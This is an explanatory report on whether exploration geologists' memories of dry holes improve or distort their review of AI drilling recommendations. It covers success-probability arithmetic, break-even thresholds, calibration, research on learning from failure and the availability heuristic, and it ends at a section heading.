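# How memories of past failures affect human review of AI recommendations in oil, gas and mineral exploration

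## How a drilling target is judged, and where AI and its reviewer come in

Exploration companies drill for undiscovered oil, gas and mineral ores, and many of the holes they drill contain nothing worth producing. An offshore well can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company first estimates how likely the well is to succeed and what a success would be worth. AI now does part of this work by helping to interpret surveys of the rock, ranking possible targets and suggesting where to drill. People still decide whether to spend the money. Many of them have had long careers and remember expensive wells that failed, including some they had argued for.

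Those memories could improve the decision or make it worse. A geologist who remembers why a nearby well failed may know something about the rock that is missing from the AI's data. But the geologist may also give one painful failure too much weight because of the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Telling the two apart requires knowing how a company judges a target.

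### From a map to a probability

A prospect is a mapped underground target that may hold oil, gas or ore but that nobody has drilled. An offshore oil prospect usually starts with a seismic survey, in which a ship sends pulses of sound into the seabed and records the echoes from the boundaries between rock layers. Interpreters trace the layers and the faults that cut them, looking for shapes in which oil could have collected. Suppose they find one, a gentle dome three kilometres down.

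For the dome to contain oil, four things must all be true. The layers must really form a closed shape (the trap). There must be porous rock inside it (the reservoir). Somewhere deeper, rock rich in organic matter must have produced oil, and that oil must have made its way into the dome (source and migration). And a layer of tight rock on top must have kept it there (the seal). Say the team puts the chances at 0.8 for the trap, 0.7 for the reservoir, 0.6 for source and migration and 0.6 for the seal. The probability of success, or PoS, is the product:

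0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.20

PoS is the estimated chance, before drilling, that a well will make a discovery of any size. Companies divide up the factors differently, but they all multiply them, which is valid only if each chance is estimated assuming the other conditions hold. The result is often lower than people expect. Every factor in the example is better than even, yet about four in five wells on such prospects would be dry holes, meaning wells that find no oil or gas able to flow. The equivalent in minerals is a barren hole. An explorer with a long career will therefore remember many dry holes even if nobody ever made a mistake.

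Explorers know that the 20% chance of success is a judgement. Peel (2016), in *Prospect risk, pot odds, and efficient drill or no-drill decision making*, calls it "soft" because it is an opinion formed on incomplete data and open to cognitive bias. Explorers treat the cost of the well and the value of a discovery as "hard" numbers because they rest on rig rates, engineering designs and mapped volumes. Teams can partly ground the chance of success in a base rate, the past success rate of comparable wells, and Peel and Brooks (2016), in *A practical guide to the use of success versus failure statistics*, treat such records as one input to the estimate. But drilling never shows what the estimate should have been because, as Peel points out, a well reveals only whether oil is there.

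Teams estimate size separately, as the success-case volume, which is the amount they expect the prospect to hold if it turns out to be a discovery. They usually give it as a range, from a P90 value, which they think a discovery has a 90% chance of exceeding, to a P10 value, which it has only a 10% chance of exceeding. The range is wide, with the P10 about four times the P90 in a set of 30 prospects that Peel takes from earlier work by Binns and Corbett. GEO ExPro's *Using AI to Estimate Hydrocarbon Prospect Size* compares Norwegian companies' ranges with the sizes of the discoveries that followed and finds a significant misfit. Chance and size need separate treatment because a forecaster can be good at estimating one and bad at the other, and because a memory of a dry hole bears mainly on the chance, while a memory of a disappointingly small discovery bears on the size.

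### The break-even chance

A PoS of 20% may be excellent or hopeless, depending on the money. Let C be the cost of a dry hole and V the net value of a discovery. If P is the chance of success, the expected value of drilling is

P × V − (1 − P) × C

Drilling breaks even when this equals zero, that is, when P × V = (1 − P) × C. Collecting the terms in P gives P × (C + V) = C, and so

break-even chance = C / (C + V)

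Peel borrows the formula from professional poker, where players call the same quantity "pot odds". If a dry hole would cost $60 million and a discovery would be worth $440 million, the break-even chance is 60/500, or 12%. The dome's 20% chance is above that, and its expected value is 0.20 × 440 − 0.80 × 60 = $40 million. A company that requires an expected return of 25% multiplies C by 1.25 in the numerator, which raises its threshold to 15%.

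Peel argues that reviewers waste effort refining the PoS when they only need to know whether it is above or below the threshold. From his experience with hundreds of prospects at BP and BHP, he reports that further work might typically move an estimate of 0.25 down to 0.20 or up to 0.30, and that larger moves are less common. A shift of the same proportion would leave the dome's PoS between 16% and 24%, still above the threshold, so an ordinary difference of opinion would not change the decision.

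A reviewer who once saw a seal fail, and who marks down only the seal, would have to cut that factor from 0.60 to below 0.36 to bring the prospect's chance of success under 12%. A cut that large would invite questions. But a reviewer who feels generally gloomy about the prospect and takes an eighth off each of the four factors arrives at 11.8%, and no single number looks unreasonable. This arithmetic isn't evidence that reviewers behave this way, but it shows that a bad memory could lead to a prospect's rejection with little notice if it lowers every factor slightly instead of one factor sharply.

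### What AI adds, and in what form

AI is used at several points between the survey and the well. *From Seismic Data to Drilling Decisions*, written for the Society of Petroleum Engineers by two reservoir engineers, Ajibade and Fiore, describes the usual workflow. For seismic interpretation, people first label some known faults, layers and salt bodies. Engineers train a neural network on those labels and run it on the whole survey. The network produces traced layer boundaries, outlines of bodies of rock and a three-dimensional volume of fault probabilities. Interpreters correct this output, and their corrections serve as labels for the next round of training.

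Ranking works on a larger scale. The model combines seismic measurements with well results, geological maps and sometimes the text of old reports, and it learns from past examples that people have labelled commercial discoveries, noncommercial finds or dry wells. It produces a map of promising areas or a ranked list of targets, with risk scores for comparison. Mustafa, Koster and Alregib, in *Explainable machine learning for hydrocarbon prospect risking*, applied machine learning to a large database of prospects to estimate the chance of drilling success. Such a model has already learned from dry wells, so a reviewer who lowers its score because of a well in the training data may be counting the same failure twice. If the well was absent from the data, or if its label recorded that it was dry but not why, the reviewer's memory adds information that the data lacked.

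In mining, AI also helps to site individual holes. *Digging for Green Tech* describes how KoBold Metals, an American exploration company, uses one model to map likely deposits and others, trained on measurements taken at the site, to pinpoint the best place to drill. Caers (2025), in *The future of AI in critical mineral exploration*, distinguishes AI that predicts from AI that plans. A planning system picks a sequence of holes and revises the plan after each result. Early on, it may choose a hole because the result will rule out one of several competing ideas about the geology, even if another hole would be more likely to hit ore. Caers names only one significant use of such planning in minerals so far, at the Mingomba copper deposit in Zambia, in which his Stanford group took part. People may still remember a barren hole as a failure even if it served its purpose by ruling out a wrong idea.

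AI models have less to learn from in mining. *Artificial Intelligence for Mineral Exploration* (Bennamoun, 2026), a survey of the field, lists an extreme scarcity of labelled examples among the main difficulties. Explorers know where some deposits are, but most of the remaining ground is untested, so it can't be labelled barren. Patterns also change from region to region, so a model that works in one district may fail in the next. One remaining gap, according to the survey, is predictions that come with a usable measure of uncertainty.

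Company announcements from 2026 cover all these uses. ExxonMobil said that AI trained on data from its Stabroek Block off Guyana had flagged four new exploration opportunities (Williams, 2026, *ExxonMobil AI Flags 4 New Guyana Oil Prospects*). Copper One Resources began drilling its first core hole designed with AI, at a copper project in Nevada (Mishra, 2026, *Copper One begins AI-designed drilling at Majuba Hill in Nevada*). Galdor Exploration, a Norwegian-led company founded in July 2026, signed an agreement with the data company TGS to use a model trained on seismic data. Galdor is looking for opportunities that conventional methods may have overlooked or underestimated (Offshore Engineer, 2026, *TGS, Galdor Partner on AI-Driven North Sea Exploration*). Under this strategy, some recommendations will contradict earlier human judgements by design.

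Equinor (2026), the Norwegian state-controlled oil company, estimates that AI produced $130 million in value and savings for itself and its partners in 2025, and more than $330 million since 2020. These totals cover all industrial uses. Monitoring of rotating machinery accounts for $120 million since 2020, and another $12 million came from planning the third phase of Johan Sverdrup, an existing field, where AI found a solution that no one had considered. For exploration, Equinor reports only amounts of work, namely a tenfold increase in its capacity to interpret seismic data and 2 million square kilometres interpreted with the AI tool during 2025. That area is uncertain, because Ocean Energy Resources (2026) reported around 700,000 square kilometres on the same day.

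In the trade press, GEO ExPro's *Norway's AlphaGo moment* goes further and credits AI with Norway's best exploration year in a decade. It points to Equinor and to Aker BP, a Norwegian producer that says it wants to become the industry's first "truly AI-first" exploration and production company. Equinor's own statement is more modest and more believable. It describes the tool as important for the geological understanding on which discoveries depend, and attributes no discovery to AI. Interpreting ten times as much rock shows that the work is faster, not that the prospects are better, and it probably means that more prospects reach the people who must approve or reject them.

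### Who can overrule it

In this report, a reviewer is a person or committee that can accept, change or reject an AI recommendation before the company commits money. A large oil company may have several reviewers in sequence. The project team's geologists can change the AI's output. An assurance team independent of the project then checks the estimates, and a management committee approves the budget, often together with partners who own shares of the licence. An override is a decision at any of these stages to change or reject the AI's recommendation.

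By the companies' own accounts, people still make the choice. Equinor says that AI generates thousands of alternatives for wells and field development and that experts concentrate on the best. KoBold Metals' *Finding the materials of the future with AI and HI* describes the company's method as combining AI with human expertise. The company's earlier article *AI Hunts* attributes its purchase of a mineral claim in Quebec only "in part" to AI predictions, and an extract reposted as *KoBold Metals* adds that geologists' judgement helped determine each drilling location. For oil and gas, Ajibade and Fiore write that geoscientists still decide whether a prospect "deserves capital".

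An example of autonomy from ExxonMobil fits the same division of labour. John Ardill, its head of exploration, said in May 2026 that AI had drilled and steered a well in Guyana through the reservoir with "no driller touching the controls", according to World Oil's *ExxonMobil says AI, policy alignment to shape exploration in the “demand decade”* (2026). He was describing how the well was drilled, and did not say that AI had chosen to drill it.

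Caers thinks people are good at imagining how a deposit could have formed and at judging whether a model is geologically plausible, but bad at avoiding cognitive bias, stating realistic uncertainty and making rational decisions under it. This is a concern because a reviewer deciding whether to approve a target needs both sets of skills, and the decision depends heavily on the weaker set. Caers is writing a personal essay based on three decades in the field, and he reports no test of reviewers.

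### Four results of a review

A recommendation to drill is good if the true chance of success is above the break-even chance, and bad if it is below. The true chance is the success rate over many wells drilled on equally strong evidence. The reviewer can accept or reject either kind of recommendation. The table uses the costs from the example and assumes the AI reports a 20% chance of success in both rows, which is correct in the first and wrong in the second.

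| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendation (real chance 20%) | Gains $40 million on average, though four wells in five are dry | Gives up $40 million on average |
| Bad recommendation (real chance 5%) | Loses $35 million on average, though one well in twenty succeeds | Avoids that loss |

*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), a study of how people use algorithmic advice, uses the usual terms under-reliance for rejecting good advice and over-reliance for accepting bad advice. According to the earlier research it reviews, always following the algorithm can beat human judgement where people are generally less accurate, but it falls short of a combination in which each corrects the other's errors, which is why a company might want a reviewer.

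Accepted recommendations lead to wells, whose results everyone can see and remember. A rejected prospect usually stays undrilled, so no one learns what drilling would have found. Even when a well is drilled, its result alone is little evidence of whether the recommendation was good, because good recommendations lead to dry holes most of the time.

A reviewer can also stop a well without rejecting it, by asking for more data. Peel warns that delaying the decision can amount to an unintentional choice not to drill, because licences expire. A count of formal overrides would miss these cases.

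### Calibration and resolution

The result of a single well is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so judging a forecaster, human or AI, requires many wells. It also requires measuring two separate qualities, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely the stated chances match the results. For example, about 30% of all prospects given a 30% chance should succeed. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate future discoveries from future dry holes.

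Suppose a company drills ten prospects with the same costs as the dome and makes two discoveries. Before drilling, Anna gave every prospect a 20% chance of success. Her calibration is perfect because two in ten succeeded, but her resolution is zero because her forecasts didn't distinguish the two discoveries from the eight dry holes. Ben gave 10% to the two prospects that succeeded and 5% to the other eight. He separated the discoveries from the dry holes without error, but his calibration is poor because his probabilities add up to 0.6 expected discoveries, and the company made two.

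If the company had compared Anna's forecasts with the 12% threshold, it would have drilled all ten targets and earned 2 × 440 − 8 × 60, or $400 million. Using Ben's forecasts, it would have drilled none. Yet Ben was better than Anna at telling which targets would be discoveries. If someone had noticed that his forecasts were always too low and had scaled them up, the company could have drilled only the two discoveries and earned $880 million.

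The same two qualities, resolution and calibration, can describe how a memory of failure affects a reviewer. The memory improves resolution if it helps the reviewer recognise which prospects share the old problem. If it makes every prospect look worse, it harms calibration, unless the earlier estimates were too high and some pessimism corrects them. Both effects can occur in one person, as they do in Ben. The distinction also applies to AI output, because a ranked list can put prospects in the right order without giving a probability that can be fairly compared with 12%.

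Ten wells are enough to illustrate the idea but far too few to judge a forecaster. If every prospect has a 20% chance of success, ten wells in a row will all be dry about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). Two or three remembered dry holes are therefore very weak evidence that a forecaster was wrong.

### Three kinds of failure memory

For someone reviewing AI advice, "having been burned before" can refer to at least three kinds of experience, each of which is evidence about something different.

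A reviewer may remember a failure of their own judgement, such as a dry well they had backed, perhaps at a 40% chance of success. If it was one of many such wells, the memory is evidence about the reviewer's calibration. By itself, it is not evidence about the new prospect or the AI, but it could reasonably make the reviewer more willing to accept outside advice.

Other failures are geological, and occurred at the same place or in the same play. A play is a group of prospects that depend on the same geological conditions, so the result of one is evidence about the others. The strength of that evidence depends on why the prospect failed. If a neighbouring well was dry because no oil ever formed in the area, the source factor should fall for every prospect in the play. The dome's chance of success hardly changes if the well was dry because a small local fault let the oil leak away. A reviewer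 who remembers that the well failed but not why will struggle to say which factor to change.

Finally, the AI itself may have ranked a target highly, and drilling found nothing there. This failure is only weak evidence about the tool's reliability, because sound recommendations often end in dry holes. It is stronger evidence if the reviewer can point to a mistake in the reasoning, such as a geological fault that the model missed, or if the developers have not changed the model since.

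A single well can leave a reviewer with all three memories. If he approved an AI-chosen well and it came in dry, he has reason to doubt the play, the tool and himself, and he may not separate the three doubts.

### The missing direct study

Searches of published work up to December 2026 found no study that measures how explorers' memories of failed wells, of any of these kinds, change their acceptance of AI recommendations. The closest material is two remarks by Caers. He says some in the industry met the first uses of AI with "a level of defensiveness", which he attributes to fear for jobs, without mentioning remembered dry holes. He also says badly curated data has led to false positives that have given AI a bad name in mining. This second remark is closer to the subject, but it is his observation and he did not measure the effect.

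Industry speakers have offered similar hints. At a March 2026 conference session reported in JPT's *AI Offers an Exploration Edge for Companies That Embrace the Technology* (2026), James Brady of the oilfield services company Baker Hughes said that a supplier must be able to explain why an AI method works, or customers will dismiss a success as a "one-off". Amy Callahan of the consultancy Accenture thought that newer companies adopt such methods more easily because they "didn't have the history" of using other technology. Her comment concerns habits formed with older tools, though, rather than memories of failed wells. For now, any claim about how such memories affect the review of AI recommendations is inferred from evidence on related questions.

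## The case that remembering failures makes reviewers better

A company that spends $60 million on a dry hole gets only knowledge of the rock in return. People who trust the memories of experienced reviewers argue that the company wastes that knowledge if a reviewer judges the next prospect as though nobody had drilled the well. On this view, a geologist who grows more cautious after a dry hole is responding sensibly to what the well revealed, and AI recommendations are safer when they are reviewed by someone who has seen how prospects fail.

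Explorers treat old wells as valuable, including wells that other companies paid for. Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, used British offshore data to fit a model in which each company chooses between drilling now and waiting to learn from competitors' wells. In the model, a perfect flow of information between companies raises the industry's surplus by 24%. That figure covers discoveries as well as dry holes, and written records as well as memories, so it supports only the argument's starting point, that old wells are valuable.

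### How far a dry hole should lower the next estimate

Suppose a company holds several prospects in an untested play. It gives the play a 0.5 chance of working, because the rock beneath may never have produced oil. If the play works, each prospect has a 0.4 chance of success, which depends on local factors such as its trap and seal. If the play doesn't work, every prospect is dry. Each prospect therefore has a PoS of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

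The company drills one prospect and finds nothing. Either the play doesn't work, which had a chance of 0.5, or it works and this prospect failed anyway, which had a chance of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Together these make 0.8, so the chance that the play works is now

0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375

and the next prospect's PoS is 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.15.

The dry hole justifies cutting the estimate by a quarter, from 20% to 15%. The next prospect is still worth drilling, because the break-even chance is 12% at the costs used earlier for the dome. A second dry hole would lower the play's chance to about 0.26 and the PoS to about 0.11, just under the threshold. Giving up after one dry hole would therefore be an overreaction, but a reviewer who still believes in 20% after two has ignored the evidence.

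In a proven play, the same dry hole doesn't change the PoS of the remaining prospects. Earlier discoveries have already shown that the play works, so each prospect's PoS stays at 0.40, provided that the company has good grounds for that figure. A reviewer who marks these prospects down because of the dry hole is treating a local failure as a regional one.

Knowing why the well was dry can even raise the next prospect's PoS instead of lowering it. If the well found traces of oil that had leaked away through a small fault, then the rock beneath did produce oil. That removes the doubt about the play, and the next prospect's PoS doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. Someone who remembered only that the well was dry would cut it to 0.15.

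Peel and Brooks provide a check on this kind of reasoning in *What to expect when you are prospecting* (2015). New information can raise or lower the PoS of a particular prospect, but the average over all possible results must equal the estimate made beforehand. In the example, the first well had a 0.8 chance of lowering the other prospects' PoS to 0.15 and a 0.2 chance of making a discovery that raised it to 0.40. The average is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.20, which matches the original estimate. Downgrades are four times as likely as upgrades but a quarter of the size. A reviewer who marks prospects down more often than up may therefore be accurate, but one who makes the frequent small cuts and never the occasional large increase is suspect.

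In the same paper, Peel and Brooks attribute most of the value of new information to the wells that a company decides not to drill. They imagine ten prospects that each start with a PoS of 0.25. After further study, two might rise to about 0.7, two end up between 0.2 and 0.3, and six fall below 0.15. Dropping those six saves the cost of six probable dry holes and gives up few of the expected discoveries. Remembering past failures would be valuable in the same way if it helped a reviewer identify which six to drop.

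### When old wells are a fair guide to new ones

Reviewers rarely have a play's chances laid out so neatly, and sometimes they have only a record of successes and failures. For that situation Peel and Brooks, in their 2016 guide to such records, recommend a formula from the eighteenth-century mathematician Laplace. If s out of n comparable wells succeeded and nothing else is known, the estimated chance for the next well is

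(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After five dry holes in five attempts, the formula gives a 1/7, or 14%, chance of success, though a reviewer who remembers those failures might conclude that the play never works. With a break-even chance of 12%, it would take seven dry holes in a row to justify stopping.

The formula requires more dry holes than the two that were enough in the worked example, because it assumes a 50% chance before anyone has drilled, which is too high for most prospects. After one dry hole it still gives 33%, well above the 20% that the company in the example believed before drilling. Peel and Brooks blend the local estimate with worldwide experience, giving the local estimate more weight when the local data are better. In their example, two local traps of a certain type both worked, which gives 75%, but only 20% of such traps work worldwide, so they settle on 35% to 40%. A reviewer's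 memory of a few wells needs to be combined with worldwide experience in the same way.

Results from old wells are a fair guide to a new prospect only under certain conditions. The old wells and the prospect must belong to the same play and resemble each other as far as anyone can tell. The old wells must have been valid tests, drilled inside the trap and where geologists expected reservoir rock. The people who chose those wells must have known about as much as explorers do now, since better surveys can improve the choice of targets. Earlier companies must not already have picked the best prospects.

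Two cases show why the last condition matters. In the Gulf of Thailand, about 40% of exploration wells on the Thai side succeeded, while a territorial dispute with Cambodia kept drillers out of the neighbouring area. Peel and Brooks accept 40% as a starting estimate for that area because it lies in the same basin and its best prospects are undrilled. In the Western Atwater fold belt in the Gulf of Mexico, four of ten large structures were successes, but those ten were all the obvious large structures, and anything left would be deeper or harder to see. An explorer who remembers this has good reason to expect a success rate below 40% for the remaining prospects.

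These conditions help the case for memory, because someone who worked on the old wells may know which of them were fair tests, but they also limit it. Peel and Brooks give the example of a play in which seals across faults failed in 6 of 60 prospects. Based on that record, the chance of a good seal is about 90%, even if the reviewer lost money on two of the six failures.

### Do organisations learn from failure?

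The arithmetic shows how large a change is justified, but not whether people who have failed perform better afterwards. The best-known evidence that they do comes from rocket launches. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), the management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied nearly half a century of attempts to reach orbit, starting with Sputnik 1 in 1957. Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate failure part 1* (2012), which reproduces parts of the study, gives the sample as 4,663 launches by 36 organisations in nine countries, with 443 failures. Madsen and Desai used a statistical model to relate each launch's chance of failing to the organisation's earlier successes and failures.

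Past failures were associated with better later results, while past successes had no detectable effect. Organisations also improved after watching others fail. The model accounted for knowledge fading over time, and *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that after a year organisations retained 89% of what they learned from failures and 34% of what they learned from successes.

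Desai's explanation is that failure makes people search for causes. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports his comparison of two space shuttle flights. Insulation broke off Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and little investigation followed. When insulation broke off Columbia, the shuttle was destroyed, its crew of seven died, and investigators recommended 29 changes. By this reasoning, a reviewer who has been through a costly dry hole has had to investigate causes that a luckier colleague could ignore.

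Madsen and Desai found that organisations improved on their own earlier record after failing, but an organisation could improve and still do worse than a rival that seldom failed. strategy+business describes organisations with past failures as less likely to fail than those with none, a reading that Madsen and Desai explicitly reject in the passages that Winnipeg Agilist reproduces. Similarly, a geologist who has drilled many dry holes might have improved without being the best person to review the AI.

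*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* raises a more serious objection, which is that the usual statistical method can find learning where there is none. The method uses counts of both an organisation's past successes and its past failures. For example, the launches an organisation makes with exactly two past failures are a run of successes that ends with the third failure. That failure always comes when the count of successes is highest, so past successes appear to make failure more likely and past failures, in turn, appear to make it less likely. When the researchers applied the method to random data with no learning in it, they usually found a statistically significant learning effect.

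The paper lists Madsen and Desai's study as an example of the method. It didn't reanalyse the rocket data, and it acknowledges that the details of individual studies may reduce the problem. But when its authors applied a safer method to more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure. If a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was 0.74 percentage points more likely to do the same, on a base of just over 1%, though the margin of error was wide.

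A note in the same paper cites a 2013 study of individuals by Staats and Gino that also poses a problem for the case. Heart surgeons in the study did better after their own successes and worse after their own failures. The statistical flaw pushes results in the opposite direction, so it doesn't easily explain this finding. An organisation can set up an inquiry and rewrite its procedures after a failure, whereas an individual reviewer may have only the memory.

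The orbital launch industry as a whole has also shown no significant improvement in fifty years, and its failure rate is above 5% per launch, according to *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024). Failures by new organisations and new rockets could be hiding progress at older organisations, but the record gives little reason to think that the industry learns much from failure.

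Even if the rocket result is sound, failures are harder to learn from in drilling. Most launches succeed, so a failure stands out and engineers can look for the part that broke. Most exploration wells are dry, often for reasons that stay uncertain. *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* (Schulze, Barlow and Angus) reports that studies have shown organisations learn from failure where failures are rare and their causes clear, but that it remains unclear when they learn where failures are common and their causes ambiguous.

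### When experienced judgement deserves trust

The case for memory depends on reviewers recognising in a new prospect trouble they have seen before, which is more specific than general learning. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), set out when to trust such recognition. Their agreement carries some weight because Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein spent much of his studying experts who got things right.

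"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that intuition is reliable only when the surroundings offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Confidence is no substitute, since people feel just as sure of intuitions that come from a misleading shortcut.

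Exploration probably meets the requirement for valid cues, at least partly. Leaking seals and missing reservoirs have physical causes, and some of those causes leave signs in the survey. The high failure rate doesn't rule out skill. Kahneman and Klein say people can acquire skill at poker, because good players recognise favourable bets even though they lose many of them.

Exploration gives reviewers poor feedback on their judgements. Years can pass between a forecast and the well that tests it. A dry hole may leave open which of the estimates was wrong, and a rejected prospect usually gives no feedback at all. Each geologist also sees few results. One who took part in three exploration wells a year for twenty years would see 60, about 12 of them discoveries at a 20% success rate, spread over different plays and kinds of trap. This resembles the feedback that financial and intelligence professionals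 get on their long-term judgements, which Kahneman describes as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" and links to overconfidence.

Experienced reviewers can still be useful. Kahneman and Klein argue that professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others. They cite a review that found expertise among soil judges and people who interpret photographs, and poor performance among stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. Spotting a badly traced fault on a seismic image is closer to interpreting a photograph, and a geologist can practise it hundreds of times and compare the results with wells already drilled. Turning that observation into a PoS of 15% instead of 20% is a different task, and geologists get far less practice at it. A reviewer's memory is therefore more trustworthy for identifying a feature that others can check than for producing a number.

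### What a reviewer may know that the AI does not

Applied to AI, the argument is that experienced people know about causes of failure that the model's data do not record. Kahneman and Klein describe an example from medicine. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a set of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a model trained on adult patients would have counted them as evidence against infection.

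The equivalent in exploration might be a well that a database lists as dry but that a geologist who was there remembers as having missed the trap. The AI would count the well as evidence against the play, and the geologist could correct an estimate that was too low. Or the files might attribute a failure to the reservoir when the people involved privately blamed the seal. Organisations have reasons to keep poor records of their failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many failures in their organisations really deserved blame. They usually answered 2% to 5%, but said that 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy. She concludes that many failures go unreported. In those cases, the people who were present may have the only accurate account.

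General comparisons of people and algorithms are less encouraging. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which statistical methods beat human judges in 63, roughly tied in 65 and lost in only 8. Algorithms did well where cues were weak, as they commonly are in exploration, largely because they applied the cues consistently. But Kahneman and Klein also say that a good algorithm needs the right variables, a body of similar cases and conditions that don't change. Exploration AI often lacks these, above all in minerals. Kahneman and Klein want people to keep supervising algorithms, but warn that supervisors tend to become passive. A reviewer who remembers a costly failure might stay more alert, although nobody seems to have tested this.

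### How to test the claim

A company could test the claim with its own prospects. Before each drilling decision, it would record the AI's PoS, the reviewer's PoS and the reason for any difference, including any well the reviewer remembered and the factor it bears on. After drilling, it would check whether the reviewers' changes had improved resolution and whether the prospects they marked down had failed for the reasons they gave. If remembering failures helps, the improvement should be largest in plays where the reviewer had seen failures, and should shrink once someone adds the remembered causes to the AI's data. Comparing experienced explorers' forecasts with beginners' would not be enough, because the two groups differ in more than the failures they have seen.

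The test would need many wells. Suppose the AI gives every prospect a 20% chance of success, and reviewers sort them into a better half that succeeds 25% of the time and a worse half that succeeds 15% of the time. That would be a valuable skill, but a company would have to drill about 250 prospects in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. It would also have to drill some of the prospects its reviewers wanted to reject, or track the results when another company drilled them.

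## The case that vivid failures distort review

A reviewer can remember a failed well accurately and still give it too much weight. An expensive, embarrassing well comes to mind easily for reasons unrelated to the next prospect, and that ease of recall can make another failure seem more likely than it is, an effect of the availability heuristic. If memory works this way in exploration, experienced reviewers will reject some sound AI recommendations and seldom learn of the mistake.

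### What makes a failure easy to recall

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, tested the availability heuristic on questions with known answers. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that begin with K come to mind quickly, while few people can search their memory for words by third letter. In a variant of the task, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

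Another of their experiments is closer to the task of remembering past wells. People listened to lists of 39 names, with 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. One group wrote down the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the very famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another group judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of its 99 members wrongly chose the sex whose names were more famous and so easier to remember.

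Tversky and Kahneman stress that ease of recall is usually a fair guide to how common something is, because people generally remember common things more easily. It misleads when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. Wilson, Bond and Shipley (2019), in *How can geologic decision making under uncertainty be improved?*, name recency, personal significance and drama as examples. A $200 million well that the reviewer had argued for and that turned out dry last year would be memorable for all three reasons, but none of them changes the success rate of comparable prospects.

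Retelling a failure may add to the effect. In memory experiments that Tversky and Kahneman review, people judged items to be more frequent if the repetitions were spread out or if they had said the items aloud. Colleagues who bring up the same dry hole at meetings for years are doing both, so one well might come to feel like several. The experiments used lists of items, so applying them to dry holes is an inference.

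Tversky and Kahneman offered everyday examples of the effects of drama and recency, such as feeling that an accident is more likely after seeing an overturned car, but didn't test them. Somewhat better evidence on drama comes from a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, which Read the Sequences' *Availability* summarises. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease and homicide was more common than suicide. In fact, disease killed about sixteen times as many as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. The obvious explanation is that people hear more about murders and accidents, but the errors alone don't prove it.

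A later finding suggests that the feeling of ease can outweigh the number of examples. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. Recalling twelve was harder, and people who did so rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe a version in which participants could blame background music for the difficulty. Those participants relied on the number of examples instead, and felt more assertive after recalling twelve than after recalling six.

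If this applied to reviewers, one easily remembered dry hole could outweigh a dozen discoveries that take effort to list. But the finding is shaky. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (Replication Index, 2021) reports that a project led by John Krosnick repeated twelve experiments with a large, nationally representative sample, and only the assertiveness study failed to replicate. The 1973 experiments are safer support for the case against vivid memories because they don't depend on this finding.

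### How the error would enter an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman describe a hypothetical clinician judging whether a depressed patient might attempt suicide. The clinician recalls past patients who did, notices that nearly all were severely depressed, and concludes that this patient is at high risk. That reasoning leaves out the many severely depressed patients who never attempted suicide, whom the clinician has less reason to remember.

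A geologist could make the same mistake with seals. In Peel and Brooks's example, seals across faults failed in 6 of a play's 60 prospects. A reviewer might remember all six failures, notice that a new prospect also relies on a fault, and mark it down heavily. The 54 seals that held are harder to recall because nothing went wrong. The reviewer's memories would be true, but the estimated chance of the new seal holding would be far below the 90% that the full record supports.

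The availability heuristic can make explorers optimistic as well as pessimistic. Most exploration wells are dry, so a reviewer who thinks of failure first is partly remembering what usually happens. Discoveries are rarer and companies celebrate them, which makes them vivid too. A geologist who once made a famous discovery may see similarities to it in too many prospects. The theory predicts that the more memorable result will have too much influence, and whether that is a dry hole or a discovery will vary by reviewer.

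### What experiments on geologists show

Wilson and colleagues cite two experiments in which geologists' backgrounds affected how they interpreted seismic images. In the 2007 experiment, experts who specialised in thrust faults, where one block of rock has been pushed up over another, were more likely than other experts to see thrust faults in an artificial image. In the 2017 experiment, geology students tended to draw a fault in the straight, simple form that dominates their teaching materials. Their interpretations became more varied after a two-week course that showed them a greater variety of faults.

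These results matter for review because a team's estimates for the trap and the seal start from an interpretation of the seismic image. But the results concern long familiarity with a type of geology, and neither experiment involved a remembered failure or asked for a probability. Wilson and colleagues' other examples of availability, such as people's fear of flying after a plane crash, are illustrations from everyday life.

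Their review also includes a 1997 experiment on hazards such as floods and volcanoes, in which people's choices changed depending on whether the same odds were described as a chance of safety or of disaster. Professional geoscientists were as easily swayed as students. This is a different bias, but the result gives some reason to doubt that geological training would protect a reviewer from availability bias.

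### Doctors after a memorable case

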